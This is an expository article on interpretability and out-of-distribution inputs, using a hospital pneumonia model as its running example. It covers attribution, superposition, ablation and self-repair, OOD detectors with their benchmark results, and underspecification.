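# Explaining black-box model predictions on inputs outside the training data

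## The task, and what makes a deep network hard to inspect

A black-box model is one whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot follow, either because its owner withholds the internals or because the internals are too complex to understand. Most large machine-learning models are black boxes for at least the second reason. People use them to assess loans, read medical scans and write text, and often want to know why a model gave a particular answer. The research field that tries to answer this question is called interpretability or explainable AI.

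Most of that research concerns inputs like those in the model's training data. The training distribution is the source that data came from, including how often it produces each kind of input. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that this source would rarely or never produce. A model still returns an output for most OOD inputs, because it is a long formula that gives a number for almost any input in the right format.

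Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of adult pneumonia patients to estimate each patient's risk of death. The admission form also has a box to tick for children. A nurse enters the details of a four-year-old, and the model returns a risk of 10%. Someone must now explain why the model gave that figure and whether the same reason would hold for the next child. The training records are of little use for answering either question because they contain no children.

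### The network and its training

The black-box model is usually a deep neural network, which passes a list of numbers, such as a patient's measurements or the brightness of each pixel in an image, through layers of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called a bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The most common is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. They stay fixed after training, while the activations change with each input.

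Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, trains a small network on 262,144 points to reproduce a landscape with a peak and a crater. The network has three inputs, two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 24 neurons each, and one output, which makes 96 + 600 + 25 = 721 parameters. (The paper gives 697, which leaves out the 24 biases of one layer.) Every step in such a network is either a weighted sum or a ReLU, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula as long as the same neurons stay on and the same neurons stay off. When a change in the input switches a neuron on or off, a different linear formula applies. The learned landscape therefore consists of flat facets joined at their edges, and Freeborn accepts that neural networks are, at least taken literally, sophisticated curve fitters.

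Training sets the parameters. A program runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired one, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and makes all those changes at once. It repeats this many thousands of times. The developers then test the network on held-out data, which are examples not used in training. They normally get these by randomly splitting one collection of examples, as Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, so the test measures performance on the training distribution only. The hospital's model could get a perfect held-out score and still behave in any way at all on children.

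### What an explanation can be

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the prediction. The scores are always relative to a reference input, or set of inputs, called the baseline. A related method, common for images, is the saliency map, which marks the pixels where a small change would alter the output most. A surrogate model is a simpler model built to imitate the complex one and interpreted in its place. The best-known surrogate method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), fits a small linear model to the network's outputs near a single input.

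Other explanations are based on mechanisms inside the model. A mechanism is a set of internal parts that together compute something a person can describe. Researchers look for mechanisms by reading activations and by ablation, which means switching off or neutralising a part to see how the output changes. A model that produces text can also explain its own answers. Lipton describes an early system in which one model played a game and another learned to put the play into words by imitating human players' explanations. That training did not require the second model's words to match how the first model chose its moves.

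Lipton also lists explanation by example, which presents the training cases that the network represents as most similar to the input. This is a problem for inputs outside the training data, because there is always a nearest training case, even if it is not very similar. For the four-year-old, it would be an adult.

All of these address why the model gave its answer, which is a separate question from whether the answer is right. Lipton discusses a real pneumonia model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. In the records, these patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. "The asthma lowered the score" was therefore a true account of the computation, and the score was a fair prediction for patients who would receive the same aggressive care. If a hospital had used the score to decide who needed that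 care, patients with asthma would have lost it and the prediction would have failed, but the explanation would still have been true. The explanation was useful because it showed doctors a reason they could object to.

Some researchers judge the prediction and its explanation together. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) count an explanation as successful only if the prediction is accurate, the explainer is faithful and the user understands the result. A correct explanation of a wrong answer therefore counts as a failure, since it may make the answer seem more credible than it should. That worry is reasonable for a customer who sees only the final screen, but the definition suits an investigator badly. On an unfamiliar input, the model may well be wrong and nobody may know yet, so an accurate account of how it went wrong is the most useful thing to have.

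Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Plausibility is the degree to which a person finds it convincing, and an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Lipton draws a comparison with college admissions, where officials have credited decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when those words hid racial or gender discrimination. Bove and colleagues cite studies in which the mere presence of an explanation raised people's trust, whatever its quality, and in which people found longer explanations more plausible. When an input is familiar, a reader's sense of what is plausible at least draws on the same world as the training data, but for the four-year-old it can mislead completely. "The risk is low because children recover quickly" sounds sensible, but the network cannot have computed this from its training, because the records contain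 no cases of children recovering or failing to recover.

Bove and colleagues treat attribution methods based on gradients (the slopes of the output with respect to each input) as faithful by design, because a closed formula defines them. This is correct in the narrow sense that the slope is the network's real slope at that point. But the slope may not answer the question the person asked, and this matters a great deal on unfamiliar inputs.

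### Where the opacity comes from

In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif observes that "opacity" can refer to a property of the AI system or to the situation of the person trying to learn about it. The two need different remedies. A firm can end secrecy by publishing a model's file, but that doesn't make the eight billion numbers in it readable.

Secrecy is the simplest reason a deep network can be hard to inspect. A company may sell a model's answers but keep its weights and training data private. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* sets this case aside, along with the case where the information is open but the reader lacks the training to understand it, to study the opacity that remains for skilled people with full access. Someone who has to explain an actual prediction cannot set these cases aside. Without the weights, they can only observe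 what the model returns for inputs they choose, and they cannot search for a mechanism inside it.

Withholding training data does a different kind of harm, which is much worse for unfamiliar inputs because an outsider cannot tell that they are unfamiliar. The nurse sees a form with a box for children and would reasonably conclude that the model had been trained on data from children. Publishing the model's weights does not solve this. Creel gives the example of the risk scores that courts use in bail and sentencing decisions, which often rely on a person's number of prior arrests. Where policing is racially skewed, the arrest counts skew the score too. This cannot be seen in the algorithm or the code, so one has to know how the data were collected. Creel calls the missing knowledge run transparency, which is knowledge of a program as it ran on one particular occasion, including the hardware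 and the input data. It can expose, among other faults, those that arise when a program receives input data its programmers did not expect, as in the four-year-old's case.

Size also makes a deep network hard to inspect. A model meets Lipton's strictest notion of transparency, simulatability, if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Freeborn's small network requires 672 multiplications, which a person could do in an afternoon with a pocket calculator. A language model with eight billion parameters needs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each word fragment it processes. At one multiplication a second, a single fragment would take about 250 years. Other kinds of models can also be too large to follow. Lipton notes that an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact network.

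The philosopher Paul Humphreys suggested that a computation becomes transparent if one imagines it slowed down until a person could examine each step. Creel objects that nobody has the time this would take, and that even a complete trace reveals less than it appears to, because it links only one input to one output. An observer with the weights could follow every neuron's response to an image and still not see why the network classified it correctly, or how much each neuron contributed. Creel therefore separates knowing which algorithm a program carries out (functional transparency) from knowing how its code carries out that algorithm (structural transparency), and argues that having one does not guarantee the other. The developers of a trained network know the learning procedure well, but not the algorithm it arrived at. Creel quotes the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who traces the difficulty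 to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in a very large number of dimensions and reasoning on a human scale.

The network performs the same number of multiplications for the child as for an adult, so an unfamiliar input does not directly make the network's size a bigger problem. But the shortcuts people use to cope with that size become less useful. Nobody reads billions of parameters, so researchers rely on summaries, such as "this neuron responds to city names", which they usually arrived at by watching the network on familiar inputs.

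Inputs also interact, and a toy version of the hospital's model shows what this does to an explanation. Let x be the severity of the illness, from 0 to 1, and let y be 1 for a child and 0 for an adult. The model computes

score = x + c · ReLU(x + y − 1),

where c is a weight. For an adult, y is 0, so the sum in the brackets never rises above zero, the ReLU returns 0, and the score is simply x. Training cannot adjust c, because on every record in the data a change in c leaves the error exactly as it was. Unless the training program also shrinks idle weights, c keeps the random value it started with. Now the nurse enters a child with severity 0.5. The brackets come to 0.5 and the score is 0.5 + 0.5c. With c = −0.8 that is 0.1, the hospital's 10%. With c = 0.8 it is 0.9. Two networks that agree on every adult disagree ninefold about the child, a small case of underspecification, in which many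 different models fit the training and held-out data equally well. The neuron responsible stayed at zero for every patient in the records, so nobody who studied the network on those patients would have seen it do anything.

The inputs in the toy model also don't always make separate contributions to the score. Suppose c = −0.8 and we want to know how much the child box mattered. Compared with an adult of the same severity, who scores 0.5, ticking the box lowered the score by 0.4. Starting from a patient of severity zero, ticking the box changes nothing, since the score is 0 before and after. Both statements are faithful to the formula but use different baselines. Because the ReLU ties x and y together, neither has a fixed share of the score. This problem never arises for adults in this model, because their score is x. The unfamiliar input therefore makes explanation harder here, since it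 can fall in a region where the network follows a different linear formula, one that no training example directly helped to shape.

### Several concepts in one neuron

Lipton's second notion of transparency, decomposability, is a weaker requirement than simulatability. It means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Even simple models can fail to meet it. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Ideally, each neuron in a network would stand for one recognisable thing, but many do not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

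A neuron can respond to more than one concept for a harmless reason. If a layer stores two concepts along perpendicular directions, and those directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons, every neuron responds to both concepts. Rotating the axes to match those directions recovers both concepts in full, for unusual inputs as well as ordinary ones. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this case to distinguish concepts that are merely misaligned with the neurons from a layer that has more concepts than dimensions.

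Superposition occurs when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French", and the hypothesis is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition deliberately by training very small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition is worthwhile when features are rare, because features that seldom occur together seldom interfere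 with each other.

Shi and colleagues work through a smaller case that needs only school arithmetic. Three features share two dimensions, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The layer adds up the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. To read a feature back, one multiplies each of the layer's two numbers by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the products, and replaces a negative result with zero. The table applies this to several inputs.

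| Strengths of the three features | What the layer holds | What the read-out returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2, 1, 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the read-out always recovers its strength exactly. When two are present, it underestimates each by half the strength of the other, so it gives zero for a feature at most half as strong as the other. Three equally strong features cancel, leaving the layer with the same two numbers as an empty input, so no read-out can tell these inputs apart. For the same reason, an input with strengths 2, 1 and 1 is indistinguishable from one that contains only the first feature, at strength 1.

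The later layers of the network receive the same two numbers as the investigator. When the input has all three features, it would therefore be faithful to explain the answer by saying that the network treated the input as if it contained nothing, even if that sounds odd to someone who can see all three.

Shi and colleagues calculate how often the read-out fails for two features that share a single dimension as opposites, each present independently with probability p. It fails only when both are present, which happens with probability p². If each feature occurs in one input out of a hundred, the failure occurs in one out of ten thousand, and held-out testing would barely register it. The guarantee is an average over the training distribution, so it doesn't protect an input that contains both features, and an input may be unfamiliar precisely because it contains both. Elhage and colleagues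 note more generally that when more features are present at once than the arrangement allows for, several different reconstructions fit the same activations. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may require cleaner directions. If so, the features present in an unusual input will tend to be the ones in superposition.

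Superposition can get worse on unfamiliar inputs if they combine features in unusual ways, but a strange input with one isolated feature would not be distorted. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that it is very unclear how far their results carry over to large networks. Their networks are tiny, and they know the features because they put them there, whereas researchers studying a large network must first estimate what its features are.

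### Parts that cover for each other

Removing part of a network to find out what it does can give the wrong answer, because other parts may make up for the loss. A part can therefore matter a good deal even when removing it changes little. McGrath and colleagues named this phenomenon in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models recall facts. When they removed one attention layer (a layer that moves information between positions in a text), another attention layer increased its effect. They found this surprising because it protects the model against a kind of damage that it never suffers in use. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found this self-repair in several models across the whole range of training text, but it was imperfect and noisy.

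More recently, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating parts are active all along, as counterweights. Suppose one part pushes an answer up by 10, and a second part, which always responds to the first, pulls it down by 3, leaving 7. Removing the first part also removes the pull, so the answer falls by 7 instead of 10. The second part has gone from −3 to 0, so it appears to have compensated for the loss. To test this, the researchers gradually reduced the signal in one or two key neurons, instead of deleting it, in four language models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 internal directions downstream, 68 responded linearly, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers had chosen the directions for their readable vocabulary, so the proportion is weak evidence about networks in general. The linear response is good evidence against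 a backup that stays inactive until another part fails, since the response of such a backup would stay flat and then jump.

Different ways of removing a part can also give conflicting results. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activations with values from other inputs.

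In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) measured redundancy directly on unfamiliar inputs. Ye trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to sort lists of three to seven numbers, then tested them on lists of eight to eleven. Ye selected parts that the gradient ranked highly but whose removal did little harm. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure divides the joint loss by the average loss from one part. The ratio is smaller when the joint loss is compared with the sum of the individual losses. The joint loss also ranged from 10 to 73 points across training runs. Still, on these longer lists, testing parts one by one would have led someone to dismiss parts that the network needed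 as a group. Ye made no matching measurement on lists of familiar length, so the experiment does not show whether redundancy misleads more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

There is still reason to expect explanations to fail outside the training data, because parts of a network may be interchangeable on the training distribution but not elsewhere. Suppose one part of the hospital's network estimates severity from breathing rate and another estimates it from blood oxygen. In adults the two signs mostly go together, so the network loses little if either part fails. But a healthy four-year-old breathes faster than a healthy adult, so the two parts give different estimates for her. The network's answer then depends on how later layers weigh the two parts, which hardly affected any adult's score. An explanation that includes only one part would pass every test on adults but could fail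 on her.

### Two routes by which unfamiliar inputs enter

In the case of the four-year-old, the input to be explained is itself OOD. Explanation methods can also introduce OOD inputs, because many of them work by running the model on altered copies of the input, and these copies may be OOD even when the original is ordinary. To find out which part of a photograph matters, a program may cover patches of it with grey squares, which few training photographs contain. To find out which of a patient's measurements matter, a program may replace some of them at random. Bove and colleagues note that explanation methods that treat the model as a black box often rely on randomly generated data, and they discuss this as a reason why the same method can give different explanations of the same case. A worse problem is that random replacement can produce an impossible patient, such as a 25-year-old who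 has smoked for forty years, and the model's score for that patient is then used to explain its prediction for an ordinary adult.

Ablation raises the same difficulty inside the network, because setting a neuron to zero may give the later layers a combination of activations that no real input produces. Ahmad and colleagues claim their straight-line law only for the range that activations naturally cover, because the response levelled off beyond it.

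A precaution against one route can fail to protect against the other. A program that checks incoming records for unfamiliar patients would catch the four-year-old but miss the ordinary adult whose explanation relies on impossible smokers. A saliency map uses only the slopes at the input itself, so it creates no strange copies. But for the child in the toy model it would show a slope of 0.2 for severity, where every adult has a slope of 1, and that 0.2 comes from a weight that training never changed. The routes can also combine. If someone explains the child's score by randomising her other measurements, the copies may fall into other regions with different formulas, and the explanation will mix the model's behaviour on her with its behaviour on children who could not exist.

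## Deciding whether an input lies outside the training data

The four-year-old is an easy case because anyone with access to the training records can see that they contain no children. Most cases are harder, partly because "outside the training data" has several meanings, and an input can be outside in one sense but not in another.

### What "outside" can mean

One definition of an OOD input is an input that the training distribution would rarely or never produce. This definition depends on probability, so if the hospital admits a 104-year-old once a decade, such a patient is OOD even if the records include one.

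An input can be outside the range of the training data without being very unusual, as a patient of 98 would be if the oldest in the records was 97. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) uses geometry to distinguish three cases. The convex hull of some points on a flat surface is the area enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them, and the idea extends to any number of dimensions. The affine hull is the whole line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space in which the points lie. Predicting at a point inside the convex hull is interpolation, predicting outside it but within the affine hull is extrapolation, and predicting outside both is what the paper calls hyperpolation. The four-year-old is outside both, because every adult in the toy model lies on the line y = 0 and ticking the child box moves the input off that line, in a direction in which the training records don't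 vary.

An input can also combine familiar parts in a new way. Very fast breathing and normal blood oxygen may each be common among the hospital's patients, while hardly anyone has both. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) uses the term covariate shift for a change in the relationships between measurements that changes in single measurements cannot account for. Many other writers use the term for any change in the inputs.

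Lastly, the relation between input and label can change, which researchers call concept shift. Suppose a new drug halves deaths from pneumonia. The next adult with pneumonia looks like thousands of patients in the records, but her risk of death is now lower. No method that examines only the inputs can detect this change, so someone has to record which patients die. As with the asthma patients, the explanation can be faithful to the model even when the prediction is wrong.

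### The convex-hull argument

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that when data has more than about 100 dimensions, a new input almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training data. The hull would therefore be a poor border between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, since almost every new input would count as unfamiliar.

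When records have many measurements, a new record can easily fall outside the convex hull of the training data even if it comes from the same source. If 1,000 training records have one measurement each, a new record from that source falls outside their range only if it is the lowest or highest of the 1,001, which has a probability of 2/1,001. If each record instead has 1,000 independent measurements, the probability that the new record stays within range on all of them is (999/1,001)^1000, or about 14%. The probability that it lands in the convex hull is lower still, because the hull fits inside the box that these ranges form.

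Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point is almost certain to fall inside the hull of the training points if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d of them, and almost certain to fall outside if there are fewer. As a rough guide, 100 dimensions would require 11 trillion training points, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. They also tested real images, using the activations of a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Using 10 of the 512 activations in one layer, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share dropped to 26% with 20 activations and 1% with 30.

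Those test images came from the same source as the training images, and networks classify most such images correctly. The hull is therefore useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because it would flag nearly every routine patient along with the four-year-old. The argument doesn't show that networks cope well with really unfamiliar inputs. Balestriero and colleagues conclude only that the field needs better geometrical definitions.

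Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the high dimension is only apparent. In small image classifiers, Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the 128 activations of the last hidden layer to eight numbers, and sometimes four, with almost no loss of accuracy. Most test images then lay inside the hull. Compression can itself put points inside the hull, however, which weakens this result. Balestriero and colleagues had used eight standard methods to flatten the corners of a high-dimensional cube to two dimensions, and many corners then appeared to be surrounded by others, even though no corner of the original cube lies in the hull of the rest. More usefully, Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to training examples was a better guide than the hull to whether the network would classify an image correctly.

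### Building a detector

A detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags those that score above a threshold. The training set is the obvious reference for what is familiar, but the hospital should set the threshold using records from the same period that were used to train neither the model nor the detector. A network usually fits its own training examples more closely than other ordinary cases, so a threshold based on them would flag too many ordinary patients.

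The next step is to choose a score. The simplest is output confidence. A classifier's last layer produces a number f_k for each class k, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The score is the largest probability:

confidence(x) = max_k [ exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)) ].

Low confidence can signal that an input is unfamiliar, and anyone who can see the output probabilities can compute it without the model's weights. But confidence can stay high far from the training data, and it can be low on familiar inputs that are difficult. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured the second problem on 56 image classifiers that shared an architecture but were trained differently. They used AUC-ROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one (0.5 is guessing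 and 1 is perfect). Confidence scored 0.91 when the familiar images were limited to those the model classified correctly, but only 0.68 when they were limited to those it misclassified. A score based on distance to the nearest training examples fell less, from 0.89 to 0.84.

Distance scores usually work on the activations of the layer just before the output, so they require access to the network's internals. Let φ(x) be the list of these activations for input x, and let μ_c be their average over the training examples of class c. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. The Mahalanobis score is

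distance(x) = min_c [ (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c) ].

The Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to departures from the average in directions where the training examples hardly vary. Suppose the hospital applies the formula directly to two measurements, breathing rate and lack of oxygen, with only one class. Each measurement has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. A patient with 2 on both gets a score of 4.2, while a patient with 2 on breathing rate and −2 on lack of oxygen gets 80. Both patients are the same straight-line distance from the average, and neither has an extreme value on either measurement, but the second has a combination that almost never occurs.

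A check on ranges alone would miss that patient. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), by Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, improves on such a check. Its method sorts the training examples into clusters, records the lowest and highest value of each activation within each cluster, and counts how many of these limits a new input breaks.

A density score is the closest to the definition of OOD. One trains a model p to estimate how probable each input is under the training distribution, and then computes

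surprise(x) = −log p(x).

Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls this the best possible method in theory, but density is very hard to estimate. Even a correct estimate can mislead in high dimensions. For example, a bell-curve distribution with 1,024 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, has its highest density at the centre. Yet nearly all samples lie between 30 and 34 units from the centre, because small deviations across many dimensions add up. An input at the exact centre would get the lowest surprise, although the source almost never produces anything near it.

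The last kind of score comes from a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones. The hospital labels last year's records 0 and an equal number of this month's records 1. An ideal classifier would then output

g(x) = p_new(x) / (p_new(x) + p_old(x)),

where p_new and p_old are the densities of the two sources. If nothing has changed, this is 0.5 everywhere, and the classifier's AUC-ROC on fresh records is also 0.5. The method requires a batch of new records. It could reveal that this month's patients differ from last year's, but with only one four-year-old there is almost nothing to train on.

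Detectors trained in advance on examples of unfamiliar inputs work less well on unfamiliar inputs from new sources. Researchers usually train such a detector on some images from an unfamiliar dataset and test it on other images from the same dataset. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) instead held out whole datasets for testing, and found that the detector had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. For a simple linear detector on ImageNet models, AUC-ROC fell from 0.99 to 0.92. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it fell from 0.95 to 0.75. A score that used no unfamiliar images reached 0.89 on ImageNet and 0.81 on CIFAR-100, so on CIFAR-100 training on unfamiliar images made the detector worse at recognising images from new sources.

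Finally, researchers set the threshold, usually so that 95% of familiar inputs pass and the other 5% are wrongly flagged as outside the training data.

### Near and far shifts

Benchmarks group unfamiliar images into near shifts, which resemble the training classes, and far shifts, which do not. Far shifts can be very easy to detect. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUC-ROC of 1.00 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 photographs from handwritten digits, but 0.92 for distinguishing them from CIFAR-100 photographs.

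Detection is harder on ImageNet. The table gives results from *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) for one ImageNet classifier. Each figure is the percentage of unfamiliar images that a detector classified as familiar, so lower is better. The last column shows results for the paper's own method.

| Unfamiliar images | Shift | Confidence | Nearest neighbours | Vendi score |
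|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (classes similar to ImageNet's) | near | 81 | 87 | 70 |
| NINCO (difficult images chosen by hand) | near | 61 | 59 | 42 |
| Textures | far | 61 | 40 | 43 |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | far | 49 | 40 | 26 |
| iNaturalist (plants) | far | 37 | 32 | 15 |

The gap between near and far is partly a matter of definition. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that the standard ImageNet groups reflect mainly how hard the images are to detect, and only secondarily how similar they are in meaning. The table therefore isn't evidence that images with similar meanings are harder to detect.

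Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a harder test from mislabeled ImageNet images. Among the validation images that an earlier review could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes, they found 655 that clearly show something outside those classes, such as a fish called a Denison barb that ImageNet labels an electric ray. Every combination of classifier and detector they tested failed to flag at least 51% of these images. For classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, the lowest miss rate was 64%.

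These images are outside the training data only in the sense that their true classes are not among the 1,000. ImageNet's own collection process produced them, at a rate of about 1 in 76 validation images, and the training images probably include similar mistakes. A detector that measures probability under the training distribution would therefore be right to accept many of them. The poor results reflect this mismatch between two meanings of "outside" as well as weak detectors.

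The hospital could not just adopt the detector that scored best on an image benchmark. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl and colleagues compared 21 detectors and found none that was best for every model. The type of shift accounted for 34% of the variation in AUC-ROC, and the pairing of model and detector for another 21%. The same researchers report in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) that methods that do well on everyday photographs often do much worse on medical and industrial images. Distance scores worked best on early layers for some medical shifts and on later layers for ImageNet.

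### How many flags are right

AUC-ROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but the share of flags that are correct does. Suppose 1% of the hospital's 10,000 records are outside the training data, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It flags 90 of the 100 unfamiliar records and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

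If 10% of the records were unfamiliar, the same detector would flag 900 correctly and 450 wrongly, so 67% of its flags would be right. The hospital seldom knows this share, which is one of the things it wants to find out. A weaker detector, matching the best result for an ImageNet-trained classifier on the mislabelled images, would catch about 36 of the 100 unfamiliar records, and only 7% of its flags would be right.

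A flag is still informative. In the original example, it raises the probability that a record is unfamiliar from 1% to 15%, and only 10 of the 9,415 records without a flag are unfamiliar. A flag may therefore justify examining the record more closely or having the model abstain, but someone explaining a flagged prediction should not assume that the record is unfamiliar. Stricter thresholds produce fewer false alarms but miss more unfamiliar records.

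### Comparing explanations instead of inputs

Some changes in the inputs don't affect the model's predictions. If the hospital starts numbering its beds differently and the model ignores bed numbers, a test on the inputs will raise a false alarm. Mougan and colleagues propose comparing feature attributions instead, and they call a change in the distribution of attributions "explanation shift".

One detector computes attributions for held-out records from the training distribution and for a batch of new records, then trains a classifier to tell the two sets of attributions apart. The attributions are mostly Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. If the classifier's AUC-ROC is near 0.5, the model uses its inputs in much the same way on both sets. If it is higher, the classifier's weights show which features the model now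 uses differently.

In one experiment, Mougan and colleagues trained a model to predict the product of two independent measurements, and then introduced a correlation of 0.2 between them. Tests on each measurement separately found no change, because neither had changed on its own, but the attributions changed clearly. When the researchers raised the correlation step by step, their measure tracked it with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.97 for a simple comparison of the model's predictions and 0.18 for a classifier on the raw inputs. The comparison with the raw-input classifier may overstate the method's advantage. The detector on the attributions was a logistic regression, which detects differences in averages. A logistic regression on the raw inputs could not have detected a change that leaves their averages the same, but a more flexible classifier could.

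The results on real data are mixed. In one experiment, income models were trained on records of White people in a US dataset, without ethnicity as a feature, and then applied to data with growing shares of other ethnic groups. Explanation shift rose with the share of new people (correlation 0.98), but so did a standard statistical test on the inputs (0.99). The method was more useful for finding the source of a change. For a model trained on 2014 data from California, the largest shift in the 2018 data was in Puerto Rico, and place of birth contributed most to it.

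Explanation shift is suited to batches, not single inputs. Across different models and detectors on the income data, AUC-ROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.63, so the attributions for one person are weak evidence of whether that person belongs to a new group. The method can also miss inputs that are plainly OOD. In the toy model with c = −0.8, a batch of children would stand out, because the child box affects their scores but not adults' scores. If training had shrunk c to zero, each child would get the same attributions as an adult of equal severity, and the detector would find no shift caused by the child box. This result would correctly reflect that the model treats children as adults, but the hospital would still need to know that the model had never been trained on a child.

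### Language models with undisclosed training data

For large language models, choosing reference data is the hard part, because developers train them on enormous collections of text that they usually don't publish. Valdenegro-Toro argues that the model must then signal when an input is unlike its training data, but its stated confidence may be a poor signal. As one example, Valdenegro-Toro cites a 2025 experiment in which Borszukovszki and colleagues asked Claude, Anthropic's model, where a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto was taken, and blurred the image in steps. Claude's final answer was Lake Como in Italy, but its stated confidence stayed between 60% and 90% throughout.

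The alternative is to pick a substitute for the training data. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) used about 40,000 harmless prompts. They turned each prompt into lists of numbers with three models, then flagged texts whose numbers were far from those of the prompts. Set to catch 95% of the texts in a benchmark of offensive language, the detector wrongly flagged 2% of harmless prompts, while the best earlier method flagged 75%. The harmless prompts were mostly instructions to an assistant and the offensive texts were social-media posts, so the detector may partly have learned to tell one kind of writing from another, as in Lee and Kang's experiments.

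Such a detector measures distance from 40,000 chosen prompts, not from the language model's training data. Offensive posts are common on the web, so the training data probably contain many of them. Someone who calls a prompt "out-of-distribution" on this evidence should name the reference set.

How easily an input can be identified as outside the training data also depends on the sense of "outside". Almost any long prompt is improbable as an exact sequence of words, so low probability alone means little. New combinations matter more, but nobody can check for them without the data. For example, a model's training data may include both tenancy agreements and Icelandic verse but no tenancy agreement in Icelandic verse. A changed relation between question and answer is sometimes easier to spot, because developers often publish the date their training data end. A question about who holds an office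 may be familiar in form, but if someone new has taken office since that date, the answer in the training data is outdated.

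## What models do outside their training data

The hospital now knows that the four-year-old is unlike any patient in its training records, but it still has to explain why the model gave her a risk of 10%. That figure depends on choices that training left open and on extrapolation, which is how the network's formula behaves beyond the region the records cover.

### Many models for the same data

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) identify underspecification as a key reason why models behave badly in real use. Training is underspecified when it can produce many models that fit equally well. Which one a developer gets depends on details that nobody chose with unfamiliar inputs in mind, such as the random seed, a number that fixes the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

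Epidemic forecasting is a simple example of the problem. The standard model has two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person passes on the disease and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so that difference can be estimated from early case counts, but β and D can't be estimated separately. A β of 0.2 with a D of 10 gives the same early curve as a β of 0.6 with a D of 2, because both give growth of 0.1 per day. But at the peak, 15% of the population is infected in the first case and only 1.5% in the second. In a simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, the forecast depended on the fitting program's starting value for D.

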